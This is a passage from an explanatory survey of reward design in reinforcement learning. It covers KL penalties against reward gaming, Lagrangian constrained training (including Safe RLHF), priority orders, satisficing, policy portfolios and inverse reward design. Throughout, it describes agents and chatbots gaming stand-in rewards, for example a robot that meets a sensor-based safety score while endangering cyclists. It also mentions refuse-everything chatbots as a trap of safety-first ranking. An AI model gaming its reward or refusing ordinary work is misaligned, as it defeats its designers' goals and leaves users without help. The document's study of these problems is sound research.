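true gain ≥ (1/r) × (stand-in gain − √((1 − r²)χ²))

Each gain is the improvement over the reference policy, in standard deviations. r is the correlation between the stand-in and true rewards under the reference policy, and χ² measures how much the new policy differs from the reference in the situations it reaches and the actions it takes there. With r = 0.8, a stand-in gain of 1 and χ² = 1, the true reward must rise by at least 0.5 standard deviations. If χ² is 4, the lower bound falls to −0.25, so the formula no longer guarantees improvement.

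Laidlaw and colleagues tested two kinds of penalty. The usual kind compares only the actions that the two policies would take in the same situation, while the other also compares the situations they reach. The table shows the true reward (higher is better), with the traffic and insulin figures in thousands:

| Task | Reference policy | No penalty | Penalty on actions | Penalty on situations and actions | Trained on true reward |
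|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Epidemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato-watering grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The first three tasks use the same simulators as Pan and colleagues, but the insulin task swaps its two rewards, so that health is the true goal and cost the stand-in. Without a penalty, gaming was disastrous. A penalty on actions prevented the disaster but brought almost no improvement on the epidemic task and none on the insulin task. Giving slightly too little insulin hardly changes any single action, but over thousands of steps it takes the patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range. For a chatbot that gives one answer and stops, the two kinds of penalty are equivalent, which may be why the usual one works fairly well there.

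These figures are for the best of several penalty strengths, which the researchers could identify only because they had the true reward. Staying close to the reference can also sacrifice most of the possible improvement. In the epidemic task, the penalty on situations and actions achieved only 11% of the gain from training on the true reward, compared with 86% in the insulin task.

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) examined four small grid worlds, with ten sets of trained policies in each. In two of the worlds, no strength of KL penalty ever ranked the truly good policy above both the cautious reference policy and the policy that gamed the reward. The penalty favoured gaming when it was weak and standing still when it was strong.

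*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that periodically replacing the reference policy with the current policy led to a higher true reward than one long stage of training, at a similar stand-in reward.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) uses the reference policy for comparison instead of keeping the new policy close to it. A person compares runs of the new policy with runs of the reference, and a neural network learns a correction to the reward, mainly by lowering it for steps in the runs the person rejects. The agent then trains again on the corrected reward. Although the reference policies were weak, this produced better ones in the traffic, epidemic and insulin simulations and in a tomato-watering grid world. The researchers simulated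 the person's choices from the true reward, so the method still needs a test with real people. In the insulin simulation, training on the corrected reward for longer than during the repairs eventually made the results worse again.

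## Replacing weights with requirements and priorities

A courier company may not know how many deliveries a unit of safety is worth but still know the lowest level of safety it will accept. It can then maximise deliveries while keeping average safety at 4 or more. This is *constrained* reinforcement learning, in which the designer maximises one goal and sets a required level for each of the others. Skalse and Abate proved that in general no Markov reward reproduces the resulting ranking of policies, but an algorithm can still search for the top-ranked policy.

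### A weight that adjusts itself

The usual algorithm is the *Lagrangian method*. It gives safety a weight, the *multiplier* λ (lambda), and changes that weight during training. Write D for average deliveries and S for average safety:

1. Start with λ = 0, so that only deliveries count.
2. Train the policy for a while to maximise D + λ(S − 4).
3. Measure S for the new policy.
4. Replace λ with max(0, λ + η(4 − S)).
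5. Go back to step 2.

The number η (eta) sets how fast the multiplier changes. While safety is below 4, the multiplier rises and safety counts for more. When safety is above 4, the multiplier falls and training can focus more on deliveries. The multiplier never goes below 0, because a negative weight would reward unsafe behavior.

If only the average matters, the courier should follow A on 60% of runs and C on 40%, which gives totals of (6, 4). B also meets the requirement but makes only 4 deliveries. The table shows what the plain method does with η = 0.15, assuming that training finds the best policy in every round. The scores leave out −4λ, which is the same for every policy:

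| Round | λ | A | B | C | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 4 | 0 | A |
| 2 | 0.6 | 10 | 6.4 | 6 | A |
| 3 | 1.2 | 10 | 8.8 | 12 | C |
| 4 | 0.3 | 10 | 5.2 | 3 | A |
| 5 | 0.9 | 10 | 7.6 | 9 | A |
| 6 | 1.5 | 10 | 10 | 15 | C |
| 7 | 0.6 | 10 | 6.4 | 6 | A |

The cycle repeats from round 7. At a multiplier of exactly 1, A and C tie at 10 and B scores 8. The robot is reckless when the multiplier is below 1 and idle when it is above 1, so the method never stops switching between the two.

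The swings average out to the right 60–40 mix, since rounds 2 to 6 use A three times and C twice. But whenever the designer stops training, the robot is left with A or C alone. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give an example in which no weighted sum of the rewards leads to the desired policy and the plain method can fail too. They add the multiplier to the state and keep updating it while the system operates, and they prove that the system's actions then follow the best policy. The courier would keep alternating between A and C in the right proportions, but it would need to measure safety on the street, which is the same difficulty that Vamplew and Foale found with running totals.

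Now suppose that every run must reach a safety level of 4. B is then the best policy, but the plain method never finds it because B doesn't score highest at any value of λ. The designer can fix this by applying λ to failures, counting each run with safety below 4 as one failure. If the company allows no failures, A scores 10 − λ, B scores 4 and C scores 0. λ rises until it passes 6, when B scores highest, and then stops changing because B never fails. This amounts to the earlier threshold rule with a penalty that adjusts automatically, and it also needs running totals in the state. In a city where some runs fail whatever the robot does, λ would grow forever, so the company has to allow some rate of failure.

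*Saute RL* (2022) is about requirements that hold with probability one. It argues that a designer can add information to the state without using a multiplier, and questions whether Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' algorithm trains a policy that meets such requirements.

### The argument against fixed penalties

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that developers of neural networks should stop using fixed weights for non-negotiable requirements. They say that a suitable weight may not exist, that finding one takes a lot of work, and that using a weight makes it hard to see what the designer has agreed to.

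Their example for the first point is to make cos(x) as small as possible while keeping sin(x) at or below a set level, with x between 0 and 90 degrees. If the level is 0.5, the answer is 30 degrees, where cos(x) is 0.87. A designer using a fixed penalty would minimise

cos(x) + c sin(x)

For any c below 1, the minimum is at 90 degrees, where sin(x) is 1 and breaks the requirement. For any c above 1, the minimum is at 0 degrees, which meets the requirement by far more than necessary. No value of c puts the minimum at 30 degrees, just as no weight selects B.

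The plain Lagrangian method doesn't solve this problem either. It circles the answer or gets stuck at one end. Ramirez and colleagues need a *damped* update, which sets the multiplier using both the accumulated shortfall and the latest one:

λ = max(0, η × sum of shortfalls so far + κ × latest shortfall)

A shortfall is the amount by which the system misses the required level, and it is negative when there is slack. The plain update uses essentially only the sum of shortfalls, which stays high for a while after the system has met the requirement. The extra term lowers the multiplier as soon as the shortfall begins to shrink. Engineers call the combination a PI controller. With enough damping, it found the right answer at every level that Ramirez and colleagues tested. A further term can respond to how fast the shortfall is changing, and according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Stooke,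 Achiam and Abbeel used both terms to reduce swings.

Damping is equivalent to adding a squared penalty for missing the required level, which is another old technique. The courier example shows why this helps. With λ at 0 and a penalty of half the squared shortfall, A scores 10 − 8 = 2, B scores 4 and C scores 0. A robot that can't randomise would therefore choose B, but one that can would follow A on 70% of runs and C on 30%, which gives totals of (7, 3) and a score of 6.5. Safety is still below 4, so the multiplier λ rises, and at λ = 1 the mix of 60% A and 40% C scores highest.

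Randomising also weakens the cosine example as an argument about reinforcement learning. Tossing a coin between 0 and 90 degrees gives an average of 0.5 for both the sine and the cosine, which meets the requirement and beats the cosine of 0.87. A policy can randomise like this, whereas a trained image classifier has one set of connections and normally can't be a mix of two networks. With randomising, the set of average totals a policy can reach has no dents where a weighted sum would miss options. The other two arguments therefore matter more for a robot judged on averages.

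To show the cost of finding a weight, Ramirez and colleagues trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits using at most half of its connections. They raised or lowered the penalty on active connections after each run until the share came within one percentage point of 50%:

| Training run | Penalty weight | Connections still active |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 84.5% |
| 2 | 1 | 25.3% |
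| 3 | 0.032 | 68.1% |
| 4 | 0.178 | 54.2% |
| 5 | 0.422 | 39.0% |
| 6 | 0.274 | 46.9% |
| 7 | 0.221 | 50.5% |

A constrained method needs one run for the same problem, according to a 2022 paper by Gallego-Posada and others, including two of the three authors here. This saves time, but any gain in quality is harder to see, because all seven networks classified at least 99.96% of the training images correctly, including the one with only a quarter of its connections. The seventh run also slightly exceeds the limit that the search was meant to enforce, while the sixth meets it.

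In a second, more persuasive experiment, a simple classifier had to sort 400 points into two classes while giving one class an average probability of at least 70%. The team tried the same 20 numbers as fixed penalties and as values of η. The penalty that came closest to 70% gave 75% and cut accuracy to 74%. The Lagrangian method reached 70% with 15 of the 20 values, at an accuracy of 84%, and the other five were too small for the multiplier to rise in time. A poor choice of η makes training slow or unstable, but it doesn't change the problem being solved, as a poor choice of penalty does.

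According to the paper, a finer search might have found a good penalty between 1 and 2.15. All 15 successful runs finished with a multiplier between 1.83 and 1.86, so a fixed penalty of about 1.83 would be an obvious candidate. A constrained run can therefore be a way to find a weight with little computation.

The third argument is about accountability. If a developer lowers a penalty, colleagues may mistake it for routine tuning, even though it relaxes the requirement. If the requirement is stated as a level instead, lowering it from 4 to 3 is a visible decision, and anyone can check whether the system reaches 4.

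Ramirez and colleagues accept that a penalty is better for a mild preference or a quantity with no natural threshold, and that fixed penalties are simple and often good enough. But they argue that an acceptable compromise can still fail to meet a requirement, and that the Lagrangian method keeps most of the ordinary training program. In their two timing tests, it took 5.2% and 1.6% longer per run. They concede that constrained training can swing or diverge, especially when a program estimates the shortfall from small samples, and that damping adds settings to tune. They think researchers should improve the methods, since a fixed penalty only moves the difficulty into choosing the weight.

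The most serious objection for a courier company is that a system can meet a requirement in training and break it afterwards. Ramirez and colleagues reply that penalties have the same weakness. That is true, but a company may trust "safety of at least 4" in a specification more than it would trust a weight.

### Constrained training of language models

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) applied the Lagrangian method to a chatbot that should be helpful without being harmful. They asked people to compare answers for helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and to mark each answer as safe or unsafe under 14 categories of harm. They trained one network to predict helpfulness and another to predict a *cost*, which is above 0 for harmful answers and below 0 for safe ones. They then trained the chatbot to maximise helpfulness while keeping the cost within a limit.

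Asking about helpfulness and safety separately made the questions easier to answer. Annotators agreed with each other 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they had to give one overall preference.

The team started with Alpaca-7B, a small open model, and ran three rounds of training. On a set of prompts chosen largely to provoke harm, the share of harmful answers fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human judges also found the final model more helpful. Its Elo rating for helpfulness rose by 364 points, which corresponds to winning about 89% of comparisons against the original. These improvements can't all be attributed to the constraint, because every round added new human judgements and the later rounds added prompts from researchers who had deliberately attacked the model.

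A comparison with fixed weights better isolates the effect of the multiplier. Dai and colleagues trained models with seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. Models trained with weights of 0.5 or less, or 5 or more, sacrificed one goal to the other. Those trained with weights of 1 and 2 did better, but GPT-4 still judged them worse than the model trained with the Lagrangian method. The team tested no weights between 1 and 2 or between 2 and 5, so it may have missed a good fixed weight. The result could also mean that changing the weight during training helps the model learn, whatever the final weight is.

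This method doesn't guarantee that the chatbot won't cause harm. Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to have a cost of 0 or less, found that impractical, and limited the average cost instead, with an adjustable margin. Nine answers with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 9 have an average cost of 0, so very safe answers can offset a very harmful one. The cost network also misjudges some answers. A version trained on data from all three rounds was wrong about whether an answer was safe about one time in seven (85.8% accuracy).

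Later methods mostly address the averaging. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) trains the model under a deliberately strict limit, then runs a statistical test before accepting it. Suppose the average cost in the test is −0.05, with a standard error of 0.04. The average looks safe, but the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence range is about 0.016, so the model fails. The paper reports that the method, tried on three small models (1.5 to 3 billion parameters), produced safe versions with high probability. The test protects against an unlucky sample, but not against errors in the cost network or against safe answers offsetting unsafe ones in the average.

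*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes another successor, RAD. It restricts the whole distribution of costs, so it comes closer to preventing such offsets. The paper's own method leaves the trained model unchanged and applies the trade-off while the model generates text, so a developer could presumably change the balance without retraining.

Other researchers have worked on the multiplier itself. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a network that gives each state its own multiplier, so a courier could weigh safety more heavily in a crowd than in an empty yard. It attributes the swings to multipliers that lag behind rapid changes in the policy, and finds that a network makes the swings worse unless the designer adds damping. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes a fixed penalty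 instead.

*Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that earlier methods had only experimental support. It proves that two new algorithms converge for conversations that can continue indefinitely, whereas Dai and colleagues trained only on single exchanges. Many of the experiments are still small. For example, *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats Dai and colleagues' objective as standard and tests its own algorithm on a model with 70 million parameters, about a hundredth the size of Alpaca-7B.

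### Priority orders

A company that can't name a level may still be sure that safety comes first. Under a priority order, deliveries count only between policies that are equally safe. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines this as a series of eliminations, with a tolerance ε for each goal except the last:

1. Find the highest average safety that any policy achieves.
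2. Keep the policies within ε of that figure and discard the rest.
3. Among those left, find the highest average for the next goal, and continue down the list.

For the courier, the highest safety total is 10. With no tolerance, only C remains, and the robot delivers nothing. The main weakness of priority orders is that the top goal usually decides everything, because exact ties are rare when goals are measured on a fine scale. A policy with totals of (9, 9.99) would lose to C, although it makes nine more deliveries and scores only 0.01 lower on safety. A chatbot that refuses every request is similar to C, because it is hard to fault on safety.

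Tolerances allow a small loss on a higher goal in order to improve a lower one. With ε = 2, safety must be at least 8, and the best mix follows A on 20% of runs and C on 80%, for totals of (2, 8). With ε = 6, safety must be at least 4, and the best mix is the same 60–40 one as before. Each stage after the first is in effect a constrained problem, so a designer can solve it with a multiplier. Unlike a fixed requirement, a tolerance sets a minimum that depends on the best available policy. If engineers discovered a policy with a safety of 16, the minimum under a tolerance of 6 would rise from 4 to 10, and the robot would have to change its behaviour even though the company's instructions hadn't changed.

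The amount of safety lost also depends on where the algorithm applies the tolerance. A simple program might apply it at each step, keeping the actions within 0.5 points of the safest and choosing the one that helps deliveries most. Over 20 steps, the robot could lose 10 points of safety while staying within the tolerance at every step.

Another option is to let safety count only up to a threshold. If anything above 4 counts as 4, B and C tie on safety and B wins on deliveries. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, report that the few existing algorithms for this had no guarantees, because the Bellman equation doesn't apply to them, and that some didn't even reach the task's goal. The threshold is a likely cause, since Shakerinava and colleagues found that priority orders without thresholds keep many of the convenient properties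 of ordinary rewards. Tercan and Prabhu propose repairs to the older algorithms and a new one based on projection. The general idea is to take the policy change that would most improve deliveries and remove any part that would reduce safety.

Companies also write priorities in words. Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a draft from September 2026, is meant to guide its models from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026), the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, and a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training. To train on such a document, a company has to turn the ranking into scores for particular answers. If it then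 adds up those scores, the priority becomes a large weight, and enough success on tasks could outweigh a small loss of control.

### Good enough on every goal

*Satisficing*, a word the economist Herbert Simon coined in the 1950s, means choosing an option that is good enough instead of seeking the best one. A company might accept any courier policy with at least 3 deliveries and a safety of at least 3. It sets a required level for every goal and maximises none, so it needs neither weights nor a priority order. Training can stop as soon as a policy reaches all the levels, which also limits how hard the system optimises an imperfect measure.

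The main objection is that "good enough" describes too many policies. B passes with (4, 4). The coin toss between A and C also passes if only averages count, because it averages (5, 5), although half its runs are reckless. So does a policy that maximizes deliveries while keeping safety at 3. Satisficing allows a system to behave moderately but doesn't require it to, so the outcome depends on which acceptable policy the learning algorithm finds first. The company also gives up easy improvements, because a policy with (4, 4) counts as no worse than one with (6, 6).

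A designer can narrow the choice by asking for the acceptable policy closest to one people already trust. Minimising the distance from this reference policy while requiring a set level of reward leads, through the Lagrangian method, to the formula chatbot developers use to limit how far a model moves. In that formula, the penalty weight β equals 1/λ, where λ is the multiplier on the reward requirement. The designer chooses how much reward is enough, and that choice determines β.

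### What the designer still has to supply

Requirements still imply an exchange rate between goals. At the 60–40 mix, raising the required safety from 4 to 5 reduces deliveries from 6 to 5, so the multiplier is 1, meaning one delivery lost per unit of safety gained. A company that refused to set an exchange rate for safety sets one when it chooses the required level, and it can read that rate from the multiplier at the end of training. If the multiplier is 50, managers may decide that the level was too strict. If it keeps growing, the requirement is probably impossible to meet.

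A required safety level of 4 could be easy to reach in a quiet warehouse and impossible at a railway station. Choosing one set of levels for every site therefore takes nearly as much foresight as choosing one set of weights. With three or more goals, the designer also has to decide which goal to maximize once the others reach their levels, or how to rank the goals by priority.

All these methods depend on a measure of each goal, and a bad measure can be more dangerous with a requirement than with a weight. If the courier's safety score still comes from its bumper sensor, a robot that makes cyclists swerve without hitting them easily meets the safety requirement. The multiplier then falls to 0, and the safety score no longer affects the reward.

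## Letting people settle the trade-off

A designer who sets weights, required levels or a priority order must do so before seeing how the robot will act on them. Hayes and colleagues add that engineers are often the wrong people to decide. For example, a town's government should decide how much flood risk to accept in return for cheaper power, and an engineer who writes the reward is guessing what it would choose.

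The designer can let people settle the trade-off either by training several policies for them to choose from afterwards, or by using a program to infer the reward from what they write, compare or judge.

### Several policies to choose from

A *coverage set* is a group of policies that includes a best one for every combining rule the user might have. Its size depends on which rules the designer allows for. If the user's rule could be any weighted sum, the courier company needs only A and C, because A or C scores highest whatever the weights are. These two policies form a *convex coverage set*. If it could be any rule under which improving a goal never lowers the score, the company also needs B, which the worst-goal rule would choose. It then needs one policy for every outcome on the Pareto front.

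A company that judges its robot only on averages and allows random choice can still use just A and C, since choosing between them with equal probability beats B on average.

With the Pareto front, the company gives up most of the assumption that one right reward exists. A manager can look at A, B and C and pick B without a formula that would rank every other policy. The company still assumes that it has measured the right goals. With a convex coverage set, the designer no longer has to pick the weights, but the company gives up much less of the assumption, because the set guarantees a best policy only to users whose preferences fit some weighted sum. By Skalse and Abate's theorem, those are the only rankings of average totals that a Markov reward could have reproduced anyway.

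Choosing later can also turn a hard estimate into an easier judgement. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a mining company that could take a gamble on exploratory digging. The gamble might bring in far more ore, but it might also leave the company unable to fulfil its contracts. The contracts state the penalty, but nobody knows what the damage to the company's reputation would cost. Suppose the gamble adds $6 million to revenue on average, with a 20% chance of a breach and a $10 million penalty. If the reputational damage costs h million, the average gain is

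6 − 0.2(10 + h) = 4 − 0.2h

The gamble is worth taking if h is below 20, so managers who see both policies only have to decide whether the damage would exceed $20 million.

A designer can also train policies with several discount factors and show people the results. This doesn't have to multiply the amount of training, because one network can take the weights or other settings as an input and reuse the same experience for every setting. Vamplew and colleagues still assume that each user has a utility function, though a user who picks from a list never has to write it down.

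### Choosing, running and reviewing

Hayes and colleagues describe a cycle in which an algorithm trains a set of policies, a person selects one, the system runs it, and people review the results. If their preferences have changed, they can switch to another policy without retraining.

A review may also show that the goals were wrong. In one of their examples, a city uses an agent to control traffic and counts pollution as a single goal. A map of the results shows high pollution around a school. The city can split the goal in two, one for pollution overall and one for pollution near schools and hospitals, and train a new set of policies. Choosing a different policy from the old set would not have reliably fixed the problem, because the totals counted pollution near a school the same as pollution near a motorway.

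Separate goals make the review more informative too. Suppose a household robot destroys a vase. If it was trained on one reward, its estimates can show only that swerving would have scored, say, 3.451 points lower. Separate estimates for each goal could show that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the dog by 0.5 percentage points. The owner can then see whether the robot overestimated the risk to the dog or gave it too much weight.

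Part of the cycle can be automatic. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent, by Hadassah Harland and others, that watches how a person reacts to each action. If the person seems displeased, the agent apologises, updates its estimate of what the person wants and switches to a matching policy.

A set of good policies doesn't include good ways of switching between them, and switching can be difficult. Hayes and colleagues mention governments that plan military purchases 10 or 15 years ahead. A new government may want a different balance of cost and protection, but changing course means cancelling orders, retraining personnel and living with an unbalanced force in the meantime.

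### A small set of language models

Keeping many policies is expensive for language models, since each may need its own training run. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026), in *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, therefore look for a small *portfolio* of models that does nearly as well as a separate model for every weighting. For any weights w, at least one model in the portfolio must satisfy

score under w ≥ (1 − ε) × best score under w − δ

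The score is the weighted sum of the average rewards, minus any penalty for moving away from a reference policy. The developer chooses ε and δ, the amounts of loss to tolerate.

The PALM algorithm lays out a grid of possible weightings and trains a model for one of them. Before training another, it checks whether its existing models are provably good enough. One check uses the fact that the best score at a weighting halfway between two others can't exceed the average of the best scores at those two.

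In the courier example, the best score is 10 when only deliveries count and 10 when only safety counts. The best score at equal weights therefore can't exceed 10, but A and C score only 5 there, so PALM has to train a policy at those weights to check for a better one. The training yields nothing above 5. At a weight of 0.75 on deliveries, the limit is then the average of 5 and 10, or 7.5, which A already scores. The same reasoning covers every other weight, so three training runs are enough to show that no policies beyond A and C are needed. A final step removes any policy that the others make unnecessary.

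Kim and colleagues prove that, with d rewards and two settings μ and α that control the losses, the portfolio never needs more than

d × (2 + (6/μ) ln(1/α))^(d − 1)

models, with ε at most 2μ. For μ = 0.1 and α = 0.01, this allows 556 models for two rewards and about 232,000 for three. The guarantee alone would be little comfort to a developer, but the portfolios in the experiments were tiny. For each task, the table describes the largest one reported:

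| Task | Rewards | Weightings on the grid | Versions made | Versions kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 2 | 13 | 6–13 | 3 |
| Safe answers | 2 | 25 | 8 | 4 |
| Helpful, harmless and humorous answers | 3 | 61 | 14 | 6 |
| General helpfulness | 4 | 14,911 | 11–12 | 5 |

In the second and third tasks, the team changed how an existing model generated text instead of training new versions. They tested each portfolio on many weightings and measured how far it fell short of the best score in the worst case. PALM's portfolios usually had a smaller shortfall than portfolios of the same size with evenly spaced or random weights. PALM made more versions before choosing which to keep, but its grid generally still helped when the team compared it with an evenly spaced grid that used a similar number of versions.

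Evenly spaced weights can produce a model that behaves almost the same as another. When asked whether it is wrong to kill rabbits for fun, the model with equal weights on two rewards gave almost the same answer as a model trained on only one of those rewards. The weights PALM chose instead, about 0.70 and 0.30, produced a noticeably different answer. The effect of a weight is hard for users as well as developers to predict. Someone who considers helpfulness three times as important as harmlessness may still dislike what weights of 0.75 and 0.25 produce, and would find it easier to look at a few actual models.

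The guarantee covers only weighted sums, and PALM would never offer B to the courier company. With PALM, the developer doesn't have to choose the weights in advance, but must still assume that every user's preferences fit some weighting of the given rewards.

### Rewarding new trade-offs

A circuit designer may want low power consumption, high speed or a small chip, depending on the product. Takeshita, Uebayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Optimal RTL Code Generation via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models*, trained language models at Hitachi to write a varied set of circuits for each specification. They rewarded the models for what each circuit added to the set, rather than giving each circuit a single total score.

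They measured this with *hypervolume*. With two goals, this is the area that rectangles drawn from the origin to each outcome cover together. Policy B, at (4, 4), covers 16, and a copy of it would add nothing. A new policy at (6, 3) covers 18, but 12 of that overlaps with B, so it adds 6.

This measure favors some policies over others, depending on where the corner is. The reckless policy A, at (10, 0), also adds nothing, because its rectangle has no height. If the corner were at (−1, −1) instead of the origin, A would add 6. Training still uses a single number, and someone has to choose the corner. But that number scores the whole set of policies, so the engineer can decide how to balance power, speed and size later.

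Each circuit that passed its tests earned 1 point plus its added hypervolume, capped at 3. The model saw its earlier circuits and their measurements before writing the next. The table shows how much of the best known front, built from all the models' results, each method covered after ten circuits:

| Training | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 19.1% | 38.4% |
| One total per circuit | 18.0% | 37.8% |
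| One total, with earlier circuits shown | 21.6% | 32.0% |
| Added hypervolume, with earlier circuits shown | 32.4% | 43.2% |

The "one total" was a product of the three measurements, not a weighted sum. When models trained on it could see their earlier circuits, they often wrote the same one again, since a repeat earned full reward. The evidence comes from only 45 test problems. For the methods that showed models their earlier circuits, the team trained on only 78 problems, chosen because smaller circuits tended to be slower. A varied set of circuits would matter less in problems where size and speed don't conflict.

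### Many goals and many people

Most algorithms that learn sets of policies are efficient only for two to four goals, according to Vamplew and colleagues. But a widely used psychological theory lists ten basic human values, and Hayes and colleagues cite a study that considered 17 goals for buying a tank. One way to limit the amount of training is to train one copy of a language model for each goal, then blend the copies' parameters to suit the user. Ten goals then need ten training runs, although a blend isn't guaranteed to be the best policy for the user's weighting of the goals. Kim and colleagues instead built portfolios for 4 of 19 available rewards, choosing rewards that overlapped little. The portfolios lost only a moderate amount of quality when users' weights covered all 19.

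People can't inspect thousands of policies either. A program can narrow the list by asking the user to compare a few of them and estimating a utility function from the answers, but then the method is still inferring a reward.

The harder problem is deciding who chooses. If the courier company lets its customers pick the policy, they may well pick A, and the pedestrians whom A endangers have no say. A vote among everyone affected takes time and has the usual faults of voting. The alternative is to score each policy with a formula that combines people's interests.

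One such formula, the *generalised Gini function*, sorts people from worst off to best off and gives the worst off the largest weight. If deliveries measure the customers' benefit and safety measures the pedestrians', a weight of 0.7 on whoever is worse off and 0.3 on the other gives A and C a score of 3 and B a score of 4. With weights of 0.55 and 0.45, A and C score 4.5 and B still scores 4. B comes first only if the larger weight is above 0.6. Another formula, *Nash welfare*, multiplies everyone's benefits and takes a root, which gives B a score of 4 and the others 0. Doubling one group's scores never changes the Nash welfare ranking, so nobody has to decide how a customer's units compare with a pedestrian's.

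These formulas protect minorities better than an average does, but they bring back the assumption of one right number. The weights now apply to people instead of goals, and choosing them is a political decision. The developer also needs to know what each group wants, and Vamplew and colleagues name the lack of suitable data as a major obstacle. Even PRISM, a collection of feedback from an unusually varied group of people, was entirely in English and drew on online workers.

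### One reward for each site

The second family addresses the difficulty of writing one reward that works everywhere. A change that fixes a robot's behaviour at one site often breaks it at another. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) lets the designer write a separate reward for each training site, and a program then infers a common reward from all of them.

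The program doesn't average the written numbers. It assumes that each written reward made the robot behave well at its own site, judged by the true reward. If θ is a candidate for the true reward, the probability that the designer would write a particular reward for a site is proportional to

exp(β × the value, under θ, of the behaviour that the written reward produces)

A larger β means a more careful designer. The program multiplies these probabilities across the sites, then multiplies the result by θ's prior probability.

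Suppose the courier robot can avoid a near miss with a pedestrian by taking a detour, and θ is how many minutes of delay it is worth accepting to avoid one near miss. In a warehouse the detour takes 2 minutes, and the designer writes a reward that makes the robot take it. On a street the detour takes 10 minutes, and the designer writes a reward that sends the robot straight on. Let θ be 1, 5 or 15, equally plausible at first, with β = 1. Assume also that half of the rewards the designer could have written lead to the detour and half to the direct route.

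| θ | Chance of choosing the detour in the warehouse | Chance of choosing no detour on the street | Product | Probability of θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.27 | 22% |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 77% |
| 15 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1% |

At a new site, the robot plans with the average of θ, about 4.2 minutes. The designer never had to find a number that worked in both places.

Ratner and colleagues tested the method with 30 people who set rewards for a grid world and 60 who set four weights for a robot arm moving near a person and a vase. Across the two studies, people took 51.4% less time on average when they wrote a separate reward for each site than when they wrote one for all the sites. The robot also had 69.8% less *regret* in new environments, meaning that it lost less of the true reward. Participants found the method easier to use.

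The advantage of separate rewards depended on whether each site was simpler than the whole problem. In further tests with five types of terrain, separate rewards helped when each site contained three or four of the types. With all five, each site was as hard as the full problem, and with two, both methods were easy. The time saved was clearest with five sites. Three sites left little time to save, and with seven or nine, writing the extra rewards took time.

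All these studies had a true reward, because the researchers wrote one and showed participants the behaviour it produced. A company may not have one. Suppose the courier's designer wants no detour in the warehouse, where the staff are alert, but wants a detour on the street, where children play. No single θ fits both choices. The conflict makes every candidate θ about 3,000 times less likely, but rescaling the probabilities to add up to 100% hides this, so the program arrives at exactly the same probabilities as before. With θ at 4.2, the robot then does the opposite of what the designer wanted in both places.

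The designer could fix this by adding a separate term for near misses with children, but would first have to notice the conflict. A program could help by reporting both which candidate fits best and how badly it fits. Although the designer doesn't have to write a common reward, the method works only if one exists.

### A written reward as evidence

Ratner and colleagues took their inference step from *inverse reward design*, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and others proposed in 2017. There, the designer writes only one reward, and the program treats it as evidence about the true reward rather than as the true reward itself. The program infers which true rewards could have led a sensible designer to write this one, given the environments the designer had in mind.

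Suppose a designer tests a self-driving car only in clear weather and forgets to say that it should slow down on wet roads. Every penalty for speed on a wet road fits the written reward equally well, since none would have changed the car's behavior in testing. The program therefore stays uncertain about how large that penalty should be. A cautious planner, which gives extra weight to the worse possibilities, will slow the car down when it rains.

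Much of the benefit comes from that caution. A robot that plans with the average reward, as in Ratner and colleagues' studies, ignores how uncertain that average is. The program also can't protect against a hazard such as wet roads if the designer left it out and the program's inputs don't represent it. Inverse reward design allows for the designer having written the wrong reward, but it still assumes that a right one exists.

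### Learning from comparisons

Most chatbot developers don't ask anyone to write a reward. People compare pairs of answers, and a network learns a score r such that

probability that people prefer x to y = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(x) − r(y))))

If people prefer x to y three times out of four, x should score about 1.1 points higher than y. The developers then train the chatbot to raise the score, which it can game just as it can a written reward.

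Raters' choices still weight the goals against each other. A rater who prefers a warm but slightly inaccurate answer to a cold, correct one has traded some accuracy for warmth. The network learns the result without any record of the reason, so nobody can look up the relative weights or change them later.

Different raters also use different weights. Suppose 60% of them prefer a short answer to a question and 40% prefer a full one. The short answer scores 0.41 points higher, as if everyone mildly preferred it, and a chatbot trained simply to maximise the score will give everyone the short answer. *LEMUR* and other work on learning several rewards from feedback tries to avoid this, but the usual method assumes a common reward. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), which uses comparisons to find new criteria for judging answers, makes this assumption explicitly, modelling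 a "true reward" as a function of hidden criteria.

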